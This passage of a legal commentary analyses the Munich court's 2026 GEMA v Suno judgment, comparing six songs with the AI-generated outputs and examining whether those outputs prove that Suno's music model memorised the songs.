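The parties hired the experts who wrote the reports on the music. According to Henneberg, the musicologist Julia Blum wrote an opinion for GEMA. A German court treats such a report as part of the party's own submissions, so it carries less weight than one from a court-appointed expert. The chamber found the notation in K 68 the most comprehensive. K 68 generally sets the notes of each original above those of the output. For "Rasputin" it adds a third line with the melody of "Kâtibim", a Turkish folk song that parts of the Boney M. song resemble. This lets a reader see which notes in "Rasputin" match the folk song and which ones the songwriters added.

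Suno's transcription differed from K 68 only at isolated points (para. 323), so the parties largely agreed on which notes the recordings contain. For five of the six songs, the chamber cites passages that Suno's expert considered creative, although the expert rated the creativity of some of them as low. It cites no such passage for "Rasputin".

GEMA submitted its detailed argument on recognisability on 3 March 2026, six days before the hearing. Suno objected that this was too late. The chamber admitted the argument because Suno had until 7 April to answer it and the proceedings had not taken significantly longer as a result.

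The technical evidence was more limited. The chamber used Suno's technical report for its account of quantisation, but found no facts in it to support another explanation for the outputs. The chamber mentions no examination of the model's parameters by either side, and it refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert on whether the model had stored or memorised the songs. The case for memorisation therefore rested on the recordings, the admitted training, the undisputed description of the generator and research on other models.

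Of the seven research papers GEMA filed, only *Bob's Confetti*, by Roh and colleagues, was about music generators. Most of the others were about language models, including models that write software. One of these, *LLMs and Memorization* (2024), lists Bernzen as an author, apparently the Anna Bernzen whom RAUE names as a member of GEMA's legal team. This does little to weaken GEMA's case, since the chamber cited the paper only to show that researchers use different standards for memorisation.

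Suno had argued that entering original lyrics was not normal use of the generator. GEMA responded with forum posts, social media content and YouTube tutorials, including one on how to make money from Suno remixes of famous songs. The chamber accepted that people were known to enter famous lyrics to make cover versions. Such examples can show that the practice exists, but not what share of users do it.

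Part of the court file is closed to the public. The chamber issued confidentiality orders on 16 February, 3 March and 6 March 2026, and the published judgment does not describe what they cover. They may protect technical details, because Suno filed briefs on 13 February, 2 March and 6 March, close to the date of each order. Outside readers therefore cannot tell whether the file contains information about the model that the published reasons omit.

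### Listening in court

The hearing took place on 9 March 2026 in courtroom 270 of the Munich Palace of Justice. The court had scheduled it for 26 January, but according to Henneberg, Suno applied to have the presiding judge removed from the case. The court rejected the application, then postponed the hearing because Suno could still appeal the decision.

At the hearing, the court played every recording in K 1 and K 3. According to Henneberg, it played the original first and then the machine-generated version. The one witness testified about the rights in Frank Farian's music, so the recordings were the only evidence about copying that the court took at the hearing.

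This was a direct way to compare the songs, but it was not a blind test. People who have just heard "Forever Young" will listen for its tune in the next recording. The outputs also contained the original lyrics, so listeners could recognise a song by its words before its melody, even though GEMA was suing only over the music. In a stricter test, listeners would have heard the outputs without the words and picked the matching song from several candidates. The chamber did have a safeguard, because it relied on the notation as well as its own hearing, and a listener's expectations don't change the written notes.

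Suno asked the court to appoint experts to assess whether the songs were original and whether they were recognisable in the outputs. The chamber refused both requests. It held that its members were familiar enough with music to judge whether copyright protected the songs. It also held that the test for the outputs was whether an average listener would recognise the songs, and that its members were average listeners (paras. 184 and 323).

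GEMA links to a web page with examples of original and AI-generated songs, so the public can compare them. It describes Suno's outputs as indistinguishable from the originals. The chamber, however, described some of the outputs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin", as simplified versions, though it held that all six songs were recognisable.

In the same statement, GEMA's general counsel, Kai Welp, said that AI systems were clearly storing significant quantities of almost complete works, and that recent academic literature suggested this was "just the tip of the iceberg". The six recordings cannot show how many works the model retained, because GEMA selected both the songs and the outputs.

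## Whether the generated audio reproduces the songs

Suno denied that the six recordings infringed copyright. It argued that none of the songs was original enough for protection, and that the recordings were free adaptations in which no protected part of any song was recognisable. The chamber identified the creative elements of each song, compared them with the output, and rejected both arguments.

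### The legal test

Under section 23(1) of the German Copyright Act, authors control altered versions of their works as well as exact copies, but not new works that keep a sufficient distance from the original. The distance is sufficient if the creative elements that justify the older work's protection are no longer recognisable in the new one (LG München I, para. 206). The chamber did not have to decide whether each output was a copy or an adaptation, because an adaptation stored on a physical medium is also a reproduction (para. 320).

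The chamber took the details of this test from the European Court of Justice's *Mio* decision of December 2025, which concerned furniture. The test is whether creative elements of the earlier work reappear in recognisable form in the later one, so the later work can infringe copyright even if it makes a different overall impression. A small part is enough if it is creative in itself. One such element in each output would therefore have been enough for GEMA, however much the rest of the recording differed.

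Much of what people hear in a pop song is not protected by copyright. In *Goldrapper* (2015), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, held that a composer's creativity can lie in the melody, rhythm, tempo, harmony, arrangement or use of instruments. Copyright does not cover very simple note sequences, familiar rhythms, or craft that merely applies the textbook rules of music. It does not cover styles either, so a generator can produce 1970s disco without infringing the rights in "Daddy Cool". But a composer can create something original by arranging common elements in a new way, so a long melody built on a falling scale or four common chords can be a protected work even though the scale and the chord sequence are not protected themselves.

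The same test favoured GEMA on "Mambo No. 5". Listeners may well recognise the riff (a short repeated figure) that the chorus takes from Pérez Prado, but the riff is generic, so the chorus is still sufficiently distant from his piece. Likewise, Suno's outputs could infringe only if the recognisable parts were creative.

### What the chamber found creative

The chamber emphasised how "Atemlos durch die Nacht" builds. The verse, pre-chorus, chorus and post-chorus have distinct melodies, and the post-chorus follows every chorus. The verse opens with the notes B and D sharp, the pre-chorus adds F sharp, and the post-chorus adds a still higher C sharp. The chorus starts on a high note and falls, and its phrases end on G sharp minor where a listener would expect the home chord, B major. Suno pointed to earlier songs with a similar move to the top note, the oldest from 1899, but the chamber found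 the move much less dramatic there.

"Daddy Cool" is much simpler, with a verse and a chorus of eight four-beat bars each. The chamber found the song's main creative element in a kind of dialogue. The sung phrases of the verse start just after the first beat of the bar, like a question, while in the chorus the same notes start on the beat, like an answer. The chamber also counted the bass riff and the string parts as creative, but accepted that the chord sequence was well known.

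"Big in Japan" is built on three neighbouring notes, F, E and D, which recur in varied forms throughout. The melody stays within a narrow range in the verse and makes large leaps in the chorus, where the chords also change faster. In the chorus of "Mambo No. 5", by contrast, the singer recites a list, and the melody repeats one two-bar phrase with slight variations over two alternating chords. The chamber regarded this deliberate monotony as the creative choice.

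Some of these descriptions come close to ideas, which copyright does not protect. Any songwriter may use questions and answers, recite a list or make each section more intense than the last. Copyright protects the particular notes and rhythms a composer uses to carry out such an idea. The chamber's findings of infringement are therefore most convincing where the output follows the notes as well as the overall plan.

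"Rasputin" was a harder case because part of its tune is older than the song. The chamber compared it with "Kâtibim", the Turkish folk song included in GEMA's notation:

- **First part of the verse:** Some stretches of melody are similar, but "Rasputin" has features that the folk song lacks, including a dotted rhythm (a long note followed by a short one) on the first beat.
- **Second part of the verse:** This clearly resembles the folk song, as does one of the riffs in the introduction.
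- **Chorus:** The folk song has nothing like it. The melody repeats a note and then descends step by step, while the harmony moves from B minor to B major.

The chamber held that joining the folk-like verse to a completely new chorus was creative and made the song as a whole original (para. 196). An output containing only the second part of the verse therefore might not infringe.

### "Forever Young" in detail

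"Forever Young" is in C major, so its melody mainly uses the white keys of a piano. The chamber based the melody's protection mostly on a pattern of falling thirds, which are drops of two steps down the scale. In the verse, the melody falls from G to E between bars 2 and 3, from F to D between bars 4 and 5, and from E to C between bars 6 and 7, starting one note lower each time.

The end of the verse is less predictable. The harmony reaches G major, a chord that usually leads back to the home chord of C major. The melody drops another third, from C to A, and ends there rather than on G, the obvious final note. Its last notes, E, C and A, form an A minor chord, so the phrase sounds unfinished. The chamber called this a melodic question mark. The song reaches a clear harmonic conclusion, on C major, only at the end of the chorus.

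The output has the same falling thirds and the same unfinished ending. In the chorus, both melodies rise to a high A and then descend through G, E and C, the three notes of the C major chord. The chamber recorded these main differences:

| Place | Original | Output | Why it did not help Suno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verse, bar 4 | Original melody | One neighbouring note differs | Barely audible |
| Verse, bar 6 | D minor chord (D, F, A) | Slightly blurred D major chord (D, F sharp, A) | Does not stand out in its context |
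| Verse, bars 8 and 16 | A minor, then G major | G major from the start of the bar | A simplification that the original also uses, in bar 32 |
| Chorus, bar 31 | Melody falls from C to A | Melody stays on C | Both notes fit the F major chord beneath them |
| Drums | Slow, half-time beat | Beat twice as fast | Changes the mood, not the composition's main features |
| Ending | Trumpet solo | No trumpet solo | The other creative elements remain |

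Only two of these differences affect the notes of the sung melody. On the chamber's account, the output therefore follows the protected melody almost note for note, which is strong evidence of reproduction even without the similarities in sound and arrangement.

McBrearty (2026), in *The GEMA v Suno Verdict dropped today. So many questions*, compared the notation GEMA had published for three of the songs. He analyses music for copyright disputes as a forensic musicologist. He considered the change from A minor to G major real but not very significant at that point in a pop song. He thought the altered D chord would jar on anyone who knew "Forever Young" well, whereas the chamber thought it hardly mattered. Both could be right under the legal test, because a listener who notices a wrong chord under a familiar tune has still recognised the tune.

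Suno also compared the song with Pachelbel's Canon and with Cat Stevens's "Wild World", whose verse melody also descends. The chamber dismissed each comparison in one sentence, with little musical explanation. The Canon does begin with the same chord pattern in another key (D major, A major and B minor instead of C major, G major and A minor). But anyone can use such a progression, and sharing it does not make the Alphaville melody less original.

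### The other five outputs

The output for "Big in Japan" is about as close to the original as the one for "Forever Young". Every note of the verse melody has an exact counterpart, and only the rhythmic phrasing differs slightly. The output keeps the verse's chords in the pre-chorus, where the original changes chords twice as fast. The chorus again has the three-note figure, the large leaps and the closing triplet, a group of three notes in the time normally taken by two. The two synthesiser riffs are much cruder than in the original, and its groove figures are missing. The chamber called the result a slightly simplified version.

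For "Atemlos", the original and the output have the same key, tempo and four sections. The chorus melody is nearly identical, and its phrases again end on G sharp minor. The clearest difference comes just before the chorus, where the original leaps to a high B, creating anticipation, while the output settles on B major. The chamber likened this to a run-up in the original and a short rest in the output. The output also lacks the introduction and the short ending, but the chamber held that missing passages do not make the remaining ones unrecognisable.

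The output for "Mambo No. 5" keeps the repeated phrase, including its upbeat of five short notes before the first full beat. It changes individual notes at the start of some phrases and at one ending. In a few places it also has C flat instead of C, which is one semitone lower and makes a minor sixth above the key note, E flat, instead of a major sixth. The chamber compared the effect to slightly flat singing and noted that the change is inconsistent. The bass has extra notes and some different chords, but still alternates between two notes in the same way. Alternating basses are common, so the melody is better evidence.

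"Daddy Cool" is less clear-cut. The chamber said that the outputs for the other five songs contained so much of the melodies and compositions that the songs were undoubtedly recognisable (para. 324). For "Daddy Cool" it said only that the original elements were recognisable. The rhythm of the verse is identical, but some notes differ. Before the end of the first phrase, for instance, the original stays on C where the output has E flat. The third chord of the sequence changes from C minor to B flat major and later to C major. The bass riff is simpler, a keyboard replaces the funk guitar and the string melodies are different. The chamber relied heavily on the question-and-answer structure and on the strings' similar role in the arrangement, which are weaker grounds than the matching vocal phrases.

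The finding on "Rasputin" is the most open to challenge, even though the chamber counted it among the five clear cases. The verse of the output follows the original, but part of that verse is close to the folk song. The chorus of "Rasputin" was not taken from the folk song. The output keeps its rhythm but has a different melody, which only partly matches the original's descending line, and the harmony moves to D major instead of B major. The chamber described the new melody as a lower second voice to the original and said this kept the original audibly present. A backing singer's harmony line can bring the main tune to mind, but a listener who knows "Rasputin" may be supplying the tune from memory, especially when the recording has the original words.

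The chamber's own findings support a stronger argument for GEMA. The chamber found that the rhythm of the output matches "Rasputin" in both parts of the verse (para. 345). If so, the output also contains the dotted rhythm that distinguishes the first part of the verse from the folk song. The chamber does not make this connection or say whether that rhythm would be creative enough on its own. GEMA's lyrics may have caused some of the rhythmic match, but that affects what the output proves about the model, not whether the output reproduces the song.

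### What Suno's expert conceded

Suno's position that none of the songs deserved protection was hard to reconcile with its own expert's report. German courts protect music of modest creativity under the "small change" (*kleine Münze*) doctrine of copyright, so even a passage that the expert rated as low in creativity could qualify. But a passage helps to prove infringement only if it reappears in the output.

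| Song | What Suno's expert accepted as creative | What happened to it in the output |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos" | The hook in the chorus, the eight bars after it, and a combination of two vocal phrases | Chorus almost identical; the following bars similar, with some notes changed |
| "Daddy Cool" | String riffs and a string melody; the vocals only to a very low degree | Different string melodies; vocals similar |
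| "Rasputin" | The chamber cites nothing | |
| "Big in Japan" | Introduction, riff between sections, and vocal melody | Riffs much simpler; vocal melody very close |
| "Forever Young" | Synthesiser figures in the introduction and the closing trumpet melody; otherwise a low degree of creativity | Trumpet melody missing; Suno said the introduction had no counterpart either |
| "Mambo No. 5" | Chorus melody, to a low degree | Melody largely the same |

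For "Big in Japan", the expert's concession helps GEMA because it accepts the originality of the vocal melody that the output follows. For "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", the expert's clearest concessions concern instrumental passages that differ or are missing in the outputs. These concessions help to show that the songs are protected works, but not that the outputs took something creative from them. On that second point, the chamber relied mainly on its own view that the vocal melodies are creative. This view is persuasive for the long melody of "Forever Young", but less so for the short phrases of "Daddy Cool".

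### Why the chamber appointed no expert

The chamber had different reasons for refusing Suno's requests for experts on originality and on recognisability.

Courts judge originality from the viewpoint of people who are reasonably familiar with music and open to it. The chamber relied on its members' own familiarity with music and on the reports by both sides' experts. It said that a court needs its own expert only in exceptional cases, for example to assess an extremely short musical sequence, citing *Goldrapper* (para. 184).

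The Bundesgerichtshof's summary of that decision supports the opposite conclusion. Members of a French gothic band accused a German rapper of copying passages of about ten seconds each from their recordings and looping them in 13 tracks. The appeal court in Hamburg held that copyright protected these passages and, like the Munich chamber, relied on reports by the parties' experts without appointing its own. The Bundesgerichtshof overturned the judgment and sent the composer's claim back for a new decision. It held that judges generally cannot separate creative work from mere craft just by listening to a recording and will normally need an expert's help, whereas the Munich chamber treated the need for an expert as the exception.

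This gives Suno a serious argument against the chamber's procedure, but there are good answers to it. GEMA's claim concerned five whole songs and a complete chorus, and a whole song is less likely than a ten-second loop to consist only of stock material. Suno's expert had also conceded some originality in five of the six. The Bundesgerichtshof requires judges to explain which elements support their overall impression, so that a higher court can check their reasoning, and the chamber did this for each song. The refusal is hardest to defend for "Rasputin", where the chamber had to separate the songwriters' contribution from a folk tune and cited no concession by Suno's expert.

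The chamber took its average-listener standard for recognisability from a line of sampling cases that includes the Bundesgerichtshof's *Metall auf Metall IV* (2020). That decision concerned a fragment copied electronically from a recording, and thus the record producer's rights. A producer's right does not depend on creativity, so it makes sense to ask only whether listeners can still recognise the fragment.

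Comparing compositions requires another step, because an average listener can say that a recording sounds like "Rasputin", but probably not whether the resemblance comes from the folk tune, a common chord sequence or something the songwriters created. The chamber therefore identified the creative elements first and then listened for them. This order is sensible, but any mistake about which elements are original carries over into the comparison.

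The analysis in the written reasons also goes well beyond what an average listener could provide. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* says the chamber conducted its own musicological analysis. The chamber discusses related keys, passing notes and unresolved chords, probably with considerable help from the parties' reports, and prints notation from GEMA's. It seems to have made at least one error. It says that a phrase in the "Daddy Cool" output ends on F sharp major (para. 336), but shortly afterwards gives what appears to be the same chord as F minor (para. 339). The error does not affect the result, though a neutral expert would probably have noticed it.

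McBrearty criticised the chamber for judging the music by ear without expert help. He wrote the day after the ruling, before the full text was public, and acknowledged that the case file might contain expert opinions. The published judgment shows that the chamber used expert reports and notation from both sides. It had no neutral musicologist, however, so his criticism still applies in that respect.

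He also reported that Suno's lawyers had wanted the court to compare plain piano versions of the originals and outputs. This would have removed the lyrics, voices and synthesiser sounds, leaving mainly melody, harmony and rhythm. It would have been a useful additional test because GEMA was suing only over the compositions, but it should not have replaced the recordings, because arrangement and instrumentation can also be creative parts of a composition. The chamber sometimes gave too much weight to how the recordings sounded. For example, it counted the cool synthesiser sound of the Alphaville outputs as a similarity, although that sound is largely a matter of style and GEMA had asked for 1980s synth pop.

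A neutral expert might well have reached the same result for most of the songs. Despite his doubts about the procedure, McBrearty found that the outputs for "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan" followed the originals more or less bar by bar. He considered many individual elements commonplace, but not their reproduction in the same order over a long stretch. He did not discuss the notes of "Rasputin", where an expert's opinion would have been most useful.

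### The distortion claim

GEMA also argued that the outputs distorted the songs. Section 14 of the German Copyright Act lets authors forbid distortions and other impairments of their works that could harm their legitimate intellectual or personal interests. Even someone with permission to use a song can violate this right. Suno denied any distortion. The chamber did not decide the question because GEMA was already entitled to an injunction for unauthorised reproduction and communication to the public (para. 407).

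The Hamburg court in the sampling case had awarded the French musicians compensation on similar grounds, because the rapper had put their gothic music into a completely different genre and added words the court considered unsuitable. The Bundesgerichtshof set that award aside along with the rest of the judgment against him. GEMA would have had to argue differently, since Suno's outputs kept the original words and a similar style. It could only have claimed that the simplified accompaniment, altered chords and off-key notes distorted the songs. The chamber had just described many of these changes as barely audible, so it would have found it hard to hold that they harmed the composers' personal interests.

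## Whether the outputs prove that the songs are in the models

A recording that follows "Forever Young" almost note for note shows what Suno's generator can produce. Whether the model's parameters contain the song is a separate question, and nobody can answer it by reading them, because they are only a very long list of numbers. In paragraphs 242 to 261 of LG München I, the chamber inferred the answer from the outputs, in six steps:

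1. Suno trained the model on the six songs.
2. GEMA used simple, open-ended prompts, which did not steer the model towards a particular musical result.
3. Lyrics and genre do not determine a melody.
4. The outputs recognisably match the songs.
5. Chance cannot explain the match.
6. Suno offered no plausible alternative explanation.

The chamber reasoned by elimination: a tune in an output can come from the prompt, from chance or from the parameters, and it ruled out the first two. Both sides accept that the parameters determine how the model responds to a prompt and what content it generates (para. 18), which supports this approach. A generator could also play a song that is not in its parameters if it looked up recordings in a separate database, but the agreed facts include no such database, and Suno itself offered evidence that its model does not work like a database.

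Suno did not dispute the first step, but training on a song does not guarantee that a model retains it. *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (2024) describes a test of a music model whose training data contained 5,566 repeated recordings. Repetition usually makes memorisation more likely, so the developers generated music from the prompts for those recordings and listened to the 50 outputs closest to the training data. They found no memorisation, so GEMA needed evidence about Suno's own model.

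### The standard of proof

Under section 286 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, judges decide by their free conviction whether a factual claim is true. They consider everything the parties have said and any evidence the court has taken, with no fixed rule for how much weight each item gets. Indirect evidence can be enough. In a 1970 case about a woman who claimed to be Anastasia, a daughter of the last Russian tsar, the Bundesgerichtshof held that judges need a degree of certainty that silences doubts for practical purposes without completely excluding them. This is stricter than the usual civil standard in England, where a claimant wins if the claim is more likely true than not.

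GEMA had proposed two easier ways to prove that the songs are in the models. One was prima facie evidence, which lets a court infer a cause from what typically happens, unless the opponent shows that something unusual may have happened. GEMA argued that a close match from a simple prompt typically means that the model has copied the song. Suno replied that no such rule of experience exists. The other was to require Suno to explain the outputs, since only Suno could examine the model. Suno said it had already done enough by describing how the model works.

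The chamber did not expressly adopt either route. It said it was convinced that the model contained the songs, so the inference has to meet the full standard of proof.

### Whether GEMA provoked the result

Suno argued that GEMA had obtained the outputs through months of targeted prompting. The chamber rejected Suno's claim that GEMA used thousands of prompts, but its summary of Suno's case also includes the correct figure of 338 (para. 71). Correcting the number therefore does not answer the objection, which is mainly about which prompts GEMA entered and why it repeated them.

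The chamber dealt well with repetition by defining a provoking prompt as one with evaluative or suggestive instructions that change the context and influence the result. Someone who enters the same text again is only taking another random sample, not guiding the generator towards a known tune as they would by asking for a higher chorus, listening, and then asking for a longer final note.

McBrearty raised this point before the full judgment was public. He noted that Suno's users can build on an earlier output, keeping its melody while changing other settings. He compared 176 fresh attempts to a slot machine, and 176 refinements to "navigating to a known destination". According to the agreed facts, GEMA entered an identical prompt each time, so these were fresh attempts. Repetition still gave GEMA more recordings to choose from, which matters for the calculation of chance below.

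The content of the prompts is a more difficult issue. Suno said that full lyrics gave the model as much context as possible about the originals. In the article that Suno filed as an exhibit, Carlini reports that researchers recover training text from language models much more easily with 500 words of context than with 50. GEMA's prompts were therefore open-ended only in that they specified no notes, since each identified a single song almost as precisely as text can.

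That precision does not undermine the inference unless the prompt also supplies the tune. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that users can make a language model output almost any text. If someone asks a model to write "cat" a thousand times, the result is not evidence that it has memorised that text. Likewise, if GEMA had entered the notes of "Forever Young", a matching output would have shown only that the generator follows instructions. So the inference depends on how much of the music was in the text GEMA entered.

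Suno also objected that entering complete lyrics broke its terms of use. The chamber rightly considered this irrelevant to memorisation, since a contract does not affect what the parameters contain.

### What lyrics can determine

Suno claimed that the number of syllables, the stresses and the punctuation in lyrics necessarily determine a song's rhythmic structure and the rise and fall of its melody. The chamber accepted that lyrics influence rhythm, since a stressed syllable usually falls on a strong beat, but not that they determine the melody. It reasoned that composers can set the same words to completely different notes, as a slow ballad or a fast dance song. For example, Franz Schubert and Heinrich Werner both wrote well-known settings of Goethe's poem "Heidenröslein".

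The strength of the evidence therefore varies between features of the music:

| Feature of the output | Could GEMA's prompt explain it? |
|---|---|
| Order of verses and choruses | Largely, because the lyrics show which lines return |
| Number of sung notes and their stresses | Largely |
| Speed and instruments | Partly, through the requested style |
| Chords | Only where they are common in that style |
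| Key | No |
| Rise and fall of the melody | Slightly |
| Exact notes of the melody | No |

The table supports GEMA's case on the songs with long, closely matching melodies. The output for "Forever Young" ends the verse on an A instead of the expected G, although nothing in the lyrics implies that note. The output for "Atemlos" is even in the same key as the original, B major, which neither the lyrics nor the word "Schlager" implies.

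"Daddy Cool" is a weaker case. The rhythm of its verse matches exactly, but the lyrics could account for part of that match, and some of the notes differ. "Rasputin" is weaker still, because the prompt could explain part of the rhythmic match, the model could have learned part of the verse melody from recordings of the Turkish folk song, and the chorus melody in the output differs from the original. The chamber did not consider whether an output might be close enough to infringe copyright but still be weak evidence of memorisation.

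### Whether chance could produce the tunes

In paragraph 258, the chamber ruled out chance as the reason the "lyrics" (*Liedtexte*) were reproduced. It probably meant the music, because GEMA had entered the lyrics itself and the rest of the sentence refers to the length and complexity of the generated music and its extensive match with the training data. The word "lyrics" may be left over from the court's earlier judgment against OpenAI, which concerned song lyrics. The chamber also noted that Suno had not suggested chance as an explanation.

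The point does hold for most of the music. Suppose that a generator has four plausible choices for each note of a 20-note melody, all equally likely and independent of one another. The number of possible melodies is

4²⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion.

Even with 352 recordings, the maximum for "Atemlos", the chance of getting a given melody at least once is about 1 in 3.1 billion.

Real melodies are more predictable than this. Most notes belong to the scale and many to the current chord, singers usually move by small steps, and phrases repeat. Lyrics and genre narrow the choice further. One way to allow for all this is to assume fewer choices per note:

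| Average choices per note | Odds of one given 20-note melody | Chance of at least one match in 352 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 3.1 billion |
| 3 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 9.9 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 10 |

If the style made nearly every note predictable, a 20-note match somewhere in 352 recordings would not be remarkable, but a much longer match would be. With an average of 1.5 choices per note, the odds of matching 60 notes by chance are about 1 in 37 billion for one recording, and about 1 in 100 million across all 352.

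The outputs also contain wrong notes, so the calculation should count near matches. With four choices per note, 1,771 versions of a 20-note melody differ from the original in at most two places. Counting all of them as matches raises the chance of a random match from 1 in 1.1 trillion to about 1 in 620 million for each recording. The chance of at least one random match in 352 recordings is still about 1 in 1.8 million.

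Repetition within a song has a larger effect. Once a generator has produced a phrase, repeating it is ordinary songwriting, so only the first appearance is strong evidence. The chorus of "Mambo No. 5" mostly repeats a single phrase. If that phrase contained ten independent notes with two choices each, the chance that at least one of eight recordings would match it is about 0.8%. That is still unlikely, but GEMA also tested other songs, so it had more chances of finding a coincidental match. The chamber's reference to long and complex music fits "Forever Young", "Big in Japan" and "Atemlos" better than "Mambo No. 5" or "Daddy Cool".

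### What a random output reveals about fixed parameters

Suno argued that individual outputs cannot show what the parameters contain, because the generator samples from probabilities and is meant to produce creative variety. The chamber replied that the networks themselves are deterministic, so it did not matter that GEMA had filed only one output per song (para. 259).

Determinism alone does not prove memorisation, since a model that had learned only the general features of disco would be just as deterministic. Random selection contains no information about any particular song, which helps GEMA's case. It can affect whether a familiar melody continues or breaks off, but it cannot repeatedly select the notes of "Big in Japan" unless the model already gives those notes a high probability. A long match is therefore evidence that the model gave those notes high probabilities, which the parameters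 determine once the prompt is fixed. One output can be enough to show that a song is in the model, though not how often the song appears in outputs.

Carlini makes the same argument about images. When he prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion with the name "Ann Graham Lotz", it produced a photograph of her that was in its training data. He concludes that the model must have stored the picture in some form, because a name does not contain enough information to produce it by chance. This argument counts against Suno, which had submitted the article. But Carlini also warns lawyers that his research looks for private data under worst-case conditions, and that they would do better to collect evidence about the model in dispute.

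A more serious scientific objection is that a model can produce the right answer without having memorised it. A language model can add two numbers correctly even if that sum was not in its training data. Morris and colleagues tested this with ordinary text. They trained models on 64-token passages with duplicates removed, then gave the models the beginnings of both training passages and unseen ones and counted how often they completed them exactly. When the training set was large enough, the models completed unseen passages almost as often as training passages. In that case, the exact matches came from general knowledge of language, so they were not evidence of memorisation.

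This is a good reason to compare songs inside and outside the training data, which GEMA did not do. But the result does not transfer directly to hit songs, because Morris and colleagues had carefully removed duplicates, while a hit may occur many times in Suno's data. A lyric can also be set to many possible tunes, whereas a predictable sentence has few likely endings.

Suno attributed any similarities to the prompts, which narrowed the range of possible outputs, and to statistical patterns the model had learned (para. 71). General features of 1980s synth pop would not explain why the output has the particular melody of "Forever Young", and patterns that link the song's words to its melody would amount to memorisation under the chamber's definition. Suno's explanation would work better for "Daddy Cool" or the chorus of "Mambo No. 5", where general patterns can account for more of the music.

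### Whether the parameters have room for the songs

Suno argued that its parameters could not store even 1% of the training data (para. 67). It also asked why the model would have selected and stored these six songs. The chamber considered the first point irrelevant because GEMA had never claimed that the model contained all the training data (para. 260). It added that GEMA did not have to explain why the model had memorised these six.

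Published estimates of how much a model can memorise allow a rough check. Morris and colleagues trained small language models, with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Each token had 2,048 possible values, which is 11 bits of information, so a sequence of 64 tokens contained 704 bits. The researchers added sequences until the total number of bits each model retained stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

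Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2 to 4 bits, based on Morris and colleagues' figure and on earlier work with invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits from a similar test with random data. The figure therefore depends on the model and the training method, and none of these tests used music.

The judgment does not give the size of Suno's model. The following calculation assumes 5 billion parameters and 10 million training recordings of three minutes each. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could memorise 18 billion bits, or 2.25 gigabytes. At 0.8 bits, it could memorise 0.5 gigabytes.

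| What the model would have to store | Size per song | Songs that fit at 3.6 bits per parameter | Songs that fit at 0.8 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| An MP3 file at 128 kilobits per second | 2.9 megabytes | 780 | 170 |
| 18,000 audio tokens of 10 bits each | 22.5 kilobytes | 100,000 | 22,000 |
| 400 melody notes and 100 chords | 0.7 kilobytes | 3.2 million | 710,000 |

The last row allows 12 bits for the pitch and length of each note and 8 bits for each chord.

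On these assumptions, Suno is right about MP3 files. One per cent of the training data would be 100,000 recordings, more than a hundred times as many as the model could hold even at the higher estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. But six MP3 files would take up less than 1% of the model's capacity at that estimate, and about 3.5% at 0.8 bits. The melodies and chords of all six songs would need about 4 kilobytes. The capacity argument therefore does not rule out memorisation of the six songs, even if Suno's model is much smaller than assumed here.

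The calculation does not show that the songs are in the models. A model also uses its parameters for general knowledge of music, and it does not store songs as scores with 12 bits per note. It needs space to turn whatever it retains into sound and to link it to the lyrics.

The same figures suggest an answer to Suno's question about the selection. Dividing 18 billion bits equally among 10 million recordings would give each 1,800 bits, less than a third of what the melody and chords need in this example. The model could not keep every composition, but training does not divide the space equally. Songs that appear many times have more influence on the parameters, and GEMA tested famous songs. In the Stable Diffusion study that Carlini discusses, he and his colleagues tested 350,000 heavily duplicated images and found near-copies of only 109. A model can retain a few items and lose nearly all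 the others without anyone choosing which.

### Why the chamber appointed no technical expert

Suno asked for a court-appointed expert on whether the model had stored or memorised the six songs or parts of them. The chamber refused for several reasons (para. 261). It held that whether parameters can count as a copy was a question of law, which an expert could not answer. Suno also wanted to prove that its model does not work like a large database, but the chamber had not assumed that it did, or that any output was an exact copy of a training item.

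These reasons are sound, but they leave out the central factual dispute, whether outputs can prove memorisation at all. The chamber said on this point that Suno had not engaged sufficiently with the studies GEMA had filed and had given no plausible alternative explanation.

This part of the refusal is easier to challenge. The burden of proof was on GEMA, and the dispute concerned how neural networks behave, a subject in which the chamber did not claim any expertise. German courts that decide a technical question without an expert normally have to explain why they know enough to do so. The chamber relied on research papers, nearly all about other kinds of model. It also did not discuss the possibility that models produce matches by generalising, which an expert would probably have raised.

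There are good arguments on the other side. Only Suno had access to the model, and it could have examined the probabilities for the six melodies and given the court the results. Suno's general description of the generator did not explain why a particular output had a particular tune, and a court need not appoint an expert to search for an explanation that the party has not offered. *Ghost in the Encoder* also notes that researchers do not yet understand how a music model reproduces a song, so an expert could not simply have found the songs in the parameters and would have had to run experiments.

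The refusal could matter on appeal. A German appeal court normally accepts the first court's findings of fact, but it must examine them again if there are specific reasons to doubt that they are correct or complete. The lack of an expert report on a disputed technical question could be such a reason.

### Tests that could have settled the matter

An expert with access to the model could have tested the competing explanations against each other:

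| Test | Expected result if the model retained the song | Expected result if lyrics and style explain the match |
|---|---|---|
| Original lyrics in a model trained without the song | The tune disappears | The tune still appears |
| Lyrics of songs outside the training data | Outputs rarely resemble those songs | Outputs resemble them about as often as they resemble the six |
| New lyrics with the same syllables and stresses | The tune usually becomes rarer | The tune still appears |
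| Probability of the original melody | Much higher than in a model trained without the song | About the same in both models |

The most informative comparison would be with a model trained without the song. Carlini describes a similar control for language models. Larger models reproduced more of a particular dataset only if they had been trained on it, so general improvement in predicting text could not explain the increase. For "Forever Young", the second model would need the same design and the same training data, except for the original recording and every cover, live or karaoke version. Training a full-sized second model would be expensive, but a pair of smaller ones could at least show how much the lyrics contribute. If listeners found the tune in none of 100 outputs from the model trained without the song, that model would probably produce it less than 3% of the time.

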